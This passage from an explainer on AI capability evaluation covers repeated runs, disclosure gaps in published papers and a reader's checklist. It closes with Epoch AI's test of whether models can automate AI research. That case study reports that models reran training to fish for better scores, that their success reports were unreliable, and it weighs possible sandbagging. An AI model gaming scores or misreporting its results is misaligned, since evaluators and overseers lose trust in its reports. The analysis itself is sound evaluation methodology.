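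They also warn that a more accurate model isn't necessarily more dependable, since Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy had improved much faster than reliability. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work, but not to work alone. They therefore think a report should say which of these uses its result supports, and should never present a single run as proof of dependable performance.

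Cost is the most obvious objection to repeating runs. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on having an agent publish an iPhone app. Anthropic's C compiler experiment cost about $20,000, so five runs would cost about $100,000. But the total can overstate the cost of a repeat. In the app experiment, 97.5% of the money went on having the agent check whether Apple had finished its review. The development itself used only $25 of tokens, so running it five times would have cost about $125.

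Repeats also use up trials that could have gone to new items. For the invented benchmark used earlier, 500 trials on 500 items gave a standard error of 2.2 points, and five trials on each of 100 items gave 4.1. A rule of five runs for every item would therefore make many estimates less precise. An evaluator could get most of what the Princeton researchers want by using 400 items, running 25 randomly chosen ones five times each and the rest once. This also takes 500 trials, and the standard error rises only to about 2.5 points. The 25 repeated items show roughly how often results change between runs, though not which of the other 375 items are unreliable.

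Repeats add little when the claim is that a model can do something. Kapoor and colleagues argue that large samples are necessary only for estimating average performance, and that finding out what is possible requires looking at the best case. For one-off experiments they recommend other safeguards: a record of every human intervention, a dry run, monitoring while the agent works, published logs and a statement of costs. These safeguards help a reader judge whether a success was genuine, which is the main question for this kind of claim. Where repeats are feasible, Kapoor and colleagues also recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget.

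Varying conditions can make scores harder to compare. If two evaluators each invent five rewordings, a difference between their results may come from the rewordings. They can avoid this by using the same published set of variations and separately reporting the score under the standard condition.

Outside evaluators often lack money, time and access to the model before release. A strict rule on repeats would be hardest for them to meet, and might leave only developers able to meet it. Kapoor and colleagues think developers should give outside evaluators early access and legal protection for tests that might break the usual terms of service.

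The Princeton case is strongest for claims about dependability, where a single run is close to useless. Those claims should require repeated runs and varied conditions. For other claims, a small repeated sample with full disclosure would probably do more good than a fixed number of runs, because readers could judge the evidence themselves.

### What published papers disclose

The audit by Gringras and Salahshoor shows how far academic papers are from this level of disclosure. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 candidates. They used a language model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task. Most were in medicine or didn't fit a single field, and the rest covered coding, law, education and scientific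 reasoning. The model also had access to the full text of 4,766 papers. Two people separately coded a sample to check the model's output.

The audit measured how far the best model in each paper trailed the best model available at the time of the test. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Gemini 4 Argon at 166 in October 2026. Among the 12,668 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could place on the index, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

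The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Most papers don't give a test date, so the audit used an assumed date of 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model on the index, the median was 3.52. Those papers may not be typical, since 28% of medical papers gave a date but only 5% of coding papers did. The median paper was behind the frontier under every assumption, but the narrow interval (10.31 to 10.45) greatly understates the uncertainty in the estimate of "about 10 points".

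Papers often omitted test settings. In the full texts, 71.9% of papers described their prompting strategy and 18.4% gave the date of the test. Of those testing a model that could use tools, only 5.6% reported whether it had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model, though that share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in early 2026. Papers in top medical journals also omit details. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 such papers, of which 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 15.1% dealt with randomness in the model's answers.

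Missing details limit what a reader can conclude from a test, but they don't show that the test was bad. An evaluator may have used a good scaffold without describing it, and the audit didn't rerun any experiments. Many papers also draw broader conclusions than their tests support. By the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts drew their conclusion about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

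Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to use more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but they found no such difference. The age of the model still matters more for a negative result, because a current model can probably do what an older one could, and may also succeed where the older one failed.

Naming the scaffold isn't always enough either. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test from the ARC series in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions too. With the reasoning kept and the history summarised instead, the model scored 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens. A report that named only the "official scaffold" would have been accurate, but readers couldn't have known from it that the model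 was losing its earlier reasoning and actions.

Benchmarks themselves can be hard to check. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in the autumn of 2026. It verified one, found three flawed, and could not judge the other four because they came with too little information.

For dangerous capabilities, readers usually depend on the developer's own account. The Frontier Model Forum says such reports may explain how the developer chose its thresholds, and that teams also look for signs of under-elicitation. Those signs are worth including in the report. For example, OpenAI admitted that the scaffolds in its gpt-oss tests were simple, so readers can see that better scaffolds are the most obvious thing left to try.

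### A reader's checklist

These questions apply the guidance and the earlier sections to a finished report. The right-hand column shows how to treat the result if the report's answer is missing or unsatisfactory.

| Question | How to treat the result otherwise |
|---|---|
| Does the conclusion name the models tested? | Apply it only to those models |
| When was the test, and were stronger models available? | Assume that a negative finding may be out of date |
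| What tools did the model have, and how did the scaffold handle long trials? | Treat a low score as a result for that scaffold |
| What were the limits on tokens and time, and how many failed trials reached them? | Treat the score as a lower bound |
| How many items were there, and how many trials of each? | Work out the highest success rate the failures allow |
| What else did the evaluators try, and on which items did they choose the final condition? | Suspect luck behind a high score and a thin search behind a low one |
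| Did anyone read the trajectories? | Suspect crashes or refusals behind a low score and cheating behind a high one |
| Did the evaluators fix the marking rule in advance, and what do they compare the score with? | Check whether another reasonable rule would change the conclusion |
| Whom does the claim concern, and what could they do that the evaluators didn't? | Limit the claim to people with the same methods and resources |

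The questions about trajectories and marking matter most for a claim that a model can do something, while a claim that it can't has to pass nearly all of these checks.

The Frontier Model Forum also suggests leaving a margin for better elicitation methods or treating a result as valid only for a limited period. A reader can do the same with an old report, even if it has no expiry date.

### The checklist applied to a test of AI research

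In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a negative finding about whether AI can automate AI research, summarised in Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a technique for training a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, and Fable 5's didn't improve performance.

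The finding does well on several of the questions. It names the models, which were recent, and makes a specific comparison. The evaluators also read the trajectories. Both models had rerun nearly identical training several times to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Epoch AI excluded those gains. The reruns are also weak evidence that the models weren't holding back, because a model trying to score low would have had no reason to inflate its score.

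A different scoring rule wouldn't have changed the conclusion. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the techniques after similar training time and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's method. Even the higher figure, which someone who didn't mind slow training might prefer, is far short of matching the paper.

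The number of attempts is harder to judge. Owen and Bye's task description gives the computing budget and the ban on internet access, but not the scaffold, token budget, reasoning effort or number of attempts. Anyone relying on the finding would need to check Epoch AI's longer report for those details. If each model had only one attempt, its failure would be compatible with a success rate of up to 95%. Ruling out rates above 5% would take 59 failed attempts by one model, which would use 177,000 hours of computing and cost $118,000 even at $2,000 an attempt.

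That arithmetic understates the evidence because it uses only whether the attempt succeeded. Each attempt contained many experiments, and the trajectories show what went wrong. Sol's small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods, and Fable 5 had nothing that worked. A model that nearly matched SDPO and then ran out of computing time would have been a much better candidate for a second attempt.

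The most serious limit is that the evaluation has only one item, SDPO. Repeated attempts at matching SDPO can't show how often the models would match other research results, some of which may suit them much better. SDPO is also a published success, and many research projects produce nothing worth publishing, so a team of people given the same instructions and computing time might often fail to match it too. A comparison with such a team would show whether the models are worse than researchers or the task is hard for everyone.

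The conditions were also more restricted than those in an AI company. Cutting off the internet kept the models from finding the SDPO paper, but also from reading other research papers and software documentation. An evaluator could instead supply a library of papers published before SDPO. A company trying to automate its research could also run many agents at once, build a special scaffold, and have its staff discard weak ideas early. The experiment provides little evidence of what the same models could do with such support.

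Tests that gave models more help strengthen the negative finding in one respect. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing its work, and both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, while Fable 5.1 started to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the paper's score. Knowing the answer should raise a score, so these failures suggest that the models had trouble carrying out the idea as well as thinking of it. The results don't show how well the newer models would invent a technique they hadn't seen.

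Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they call their results early, note that progress has been exceptionally fast, and plan to repeat the test. They seem right to be cautious about how long their conclusion will hold. In their November report for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

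The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the reported one. In this set-up, with 3,000 hours of computing and no internet, neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol invented a training technique comparable to SDPO, and both models' reports of success were unreliable. To conclude that current AI can't do this kind of research, evaluators would have to test several discoveries that the newest models haven't seen, with repeated attempts and at least one other strong scaffold.
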